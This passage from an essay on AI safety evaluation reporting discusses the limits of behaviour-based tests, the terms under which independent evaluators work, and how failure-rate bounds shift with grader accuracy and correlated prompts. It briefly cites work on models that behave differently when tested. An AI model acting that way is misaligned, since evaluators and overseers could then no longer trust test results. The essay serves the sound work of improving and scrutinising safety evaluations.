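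Barnett and Thiergart's view of misalignment has held up best. Srivastava and Santos-Grueiro have since proved versions of it for models that behave differently when tested. Barnett and Thiergart limit their argument to evaluations based on observed behaviour, so it doesn't rule out evidence from inside the model. The argument is also about what evaluations can guarantee, so a run that finds no failures can still be strong evidence against a common failure.

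### Cost, secrecy and false precision

In reply to the objection that detailed reporting costs too much, Kaur says that developers already hold most of the data when they finish an evaluation. This is true of the counts, the unit of trial and the bound, which add a few lines to a report, but less true of the success rates against control models. In the red-team example, the developer ran 20 extra campaigns to interpret one, and the result was still uncertain. A developer with a small budget should publish the counts, the unit of trial and the bound for every test, and keep control trials for harms that could determine whether the model is released.

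The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. "No failures in 520 trials" helps an attacker very little, but a list of untested languages could show where to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's answer, which is to give outsiders deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

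How far readers can rely on such evaluators depends on the terms they work under. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers disclosed this and reported that nothing was redacted and that they had not changed their conclusions. They also called the review relatively lightweight because they had used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. For its later review of automated research, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted parts. Apollo Research has a similar right to describe the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

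The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for this kind of openness about methods, findings, access and terms. It also asks evaluators to keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Without such conditions, readers have to trust that the developer has left out nothing important. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praises the company for disclosing alarming information it could have withheld, but the praise assumes that it isn't silently omitting the worst.

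The third objection is that exact figures can look more certain than they are. An upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, based on 520 clean responses, assumes independent trials and a perfect grader. If the grader catches only one failure in five, the bound is 2.9%. If the prompts come in families of ten that always get the same verdict, the bound is 5.6%. With both problems, it is about 28%. Publishing 0.57% alone would mislead readers more than publishing no bound.

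Leaving out the numbers doesn't reduce the uncertainty, though. Two people can agree that a risk is "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000, and neither can later find out who was right. The developer can instead publish all four bounds with the assumption behind each. If the assumptions change the answer by a factor of 50, as they do here, the next step is to check the grader and the prompts before running a larger test.
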